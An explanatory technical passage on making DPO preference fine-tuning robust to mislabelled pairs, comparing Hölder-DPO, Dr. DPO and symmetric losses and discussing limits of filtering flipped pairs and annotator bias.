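Mislabelled preference pairs appear to be common. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that more than 25 per cent of the comparisons in a widely used Anthropic dataset are inconsistent. They call a preference loss redescending if the influence of a flipped pair shrinks to zero as the probability the model gives its label approaches zero. DPO lacks this property because its loss is convex, so the influence of a flipped pair never shrinks in this way.

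Hölder-DPO replaces the measure of distance between the model and the data that DPO implicitly minimises. The model gives the recorded choice a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Under DPO, a flipped pair has a pull of 1 − p. Hölder-DPO multiplies this by p^γ, for some γ above 0, which gives p^γ(1 − p), the same weight as in generalised cross entropy. With γ = 1, a pair at g = −5 has a pull of 0.007, compared with 0.993 under DPO.

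The DPO variant Dr. DPO may be redescending, although Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier variant of DPO is. They give its objective as −β′ log E[p^(1/β′)], where E is the average over all pairs. Differentiating this gives each pair a weight proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p), which also approaches zero as p does.

Training with a bounded loss is easier to start in preference fine-tuning than in image classification. There are only two classes, and training normally begins from the reference model, where g = 0 and p = 0.5 for every pair. No pair starts on the flat part of the loss, so this avoids the underfitting that occurs with many classes.

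After training, Fujisawa and colleagues use p to find likely mislabelled pairs, and they report that removing those pairs improved several training methods. The theory behind this step assumes that a model fitted to clean data would give flipped pairs a probability near zero, which is reasonable when one response is clearly better. But when two responses are almost equally good, a flipped pair may have a p of 0.4, and neither the loss nor the ranking would single it out. A sincere but unusual preference can have a p so low that it looks exactly like an error.

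The other option is a symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid or ramp loss, which Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use in place of DPO's logistic loss in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They also show that pairwise comparisons simplify noise whose error rate depends on whether the first or second response is better. Swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the score, so the loss doesn't change, and swapping them at random gives both labels the same error rate. For example, if the first response is better in 80 per cent of pairs, and annotators always label these correctly but get half of the other pairs wrong, both labels have an error rate of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, after random swapping.

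That rate is an average, however. If annotators favour one company's model whatever it writes, the errors fall only on pairs in which the other model did better, and swapping doesn't move them to other pairs. A symmetric loss then gives those pairs less weight, which can change the result if the model being trained can't rank every pair correctly.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking of the responses is enough for the trained model to improve on the reference model. The improvement can be small, though, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another. The logistic loss estimates that difference when the labels are clean, but the sigmoid loss can't.
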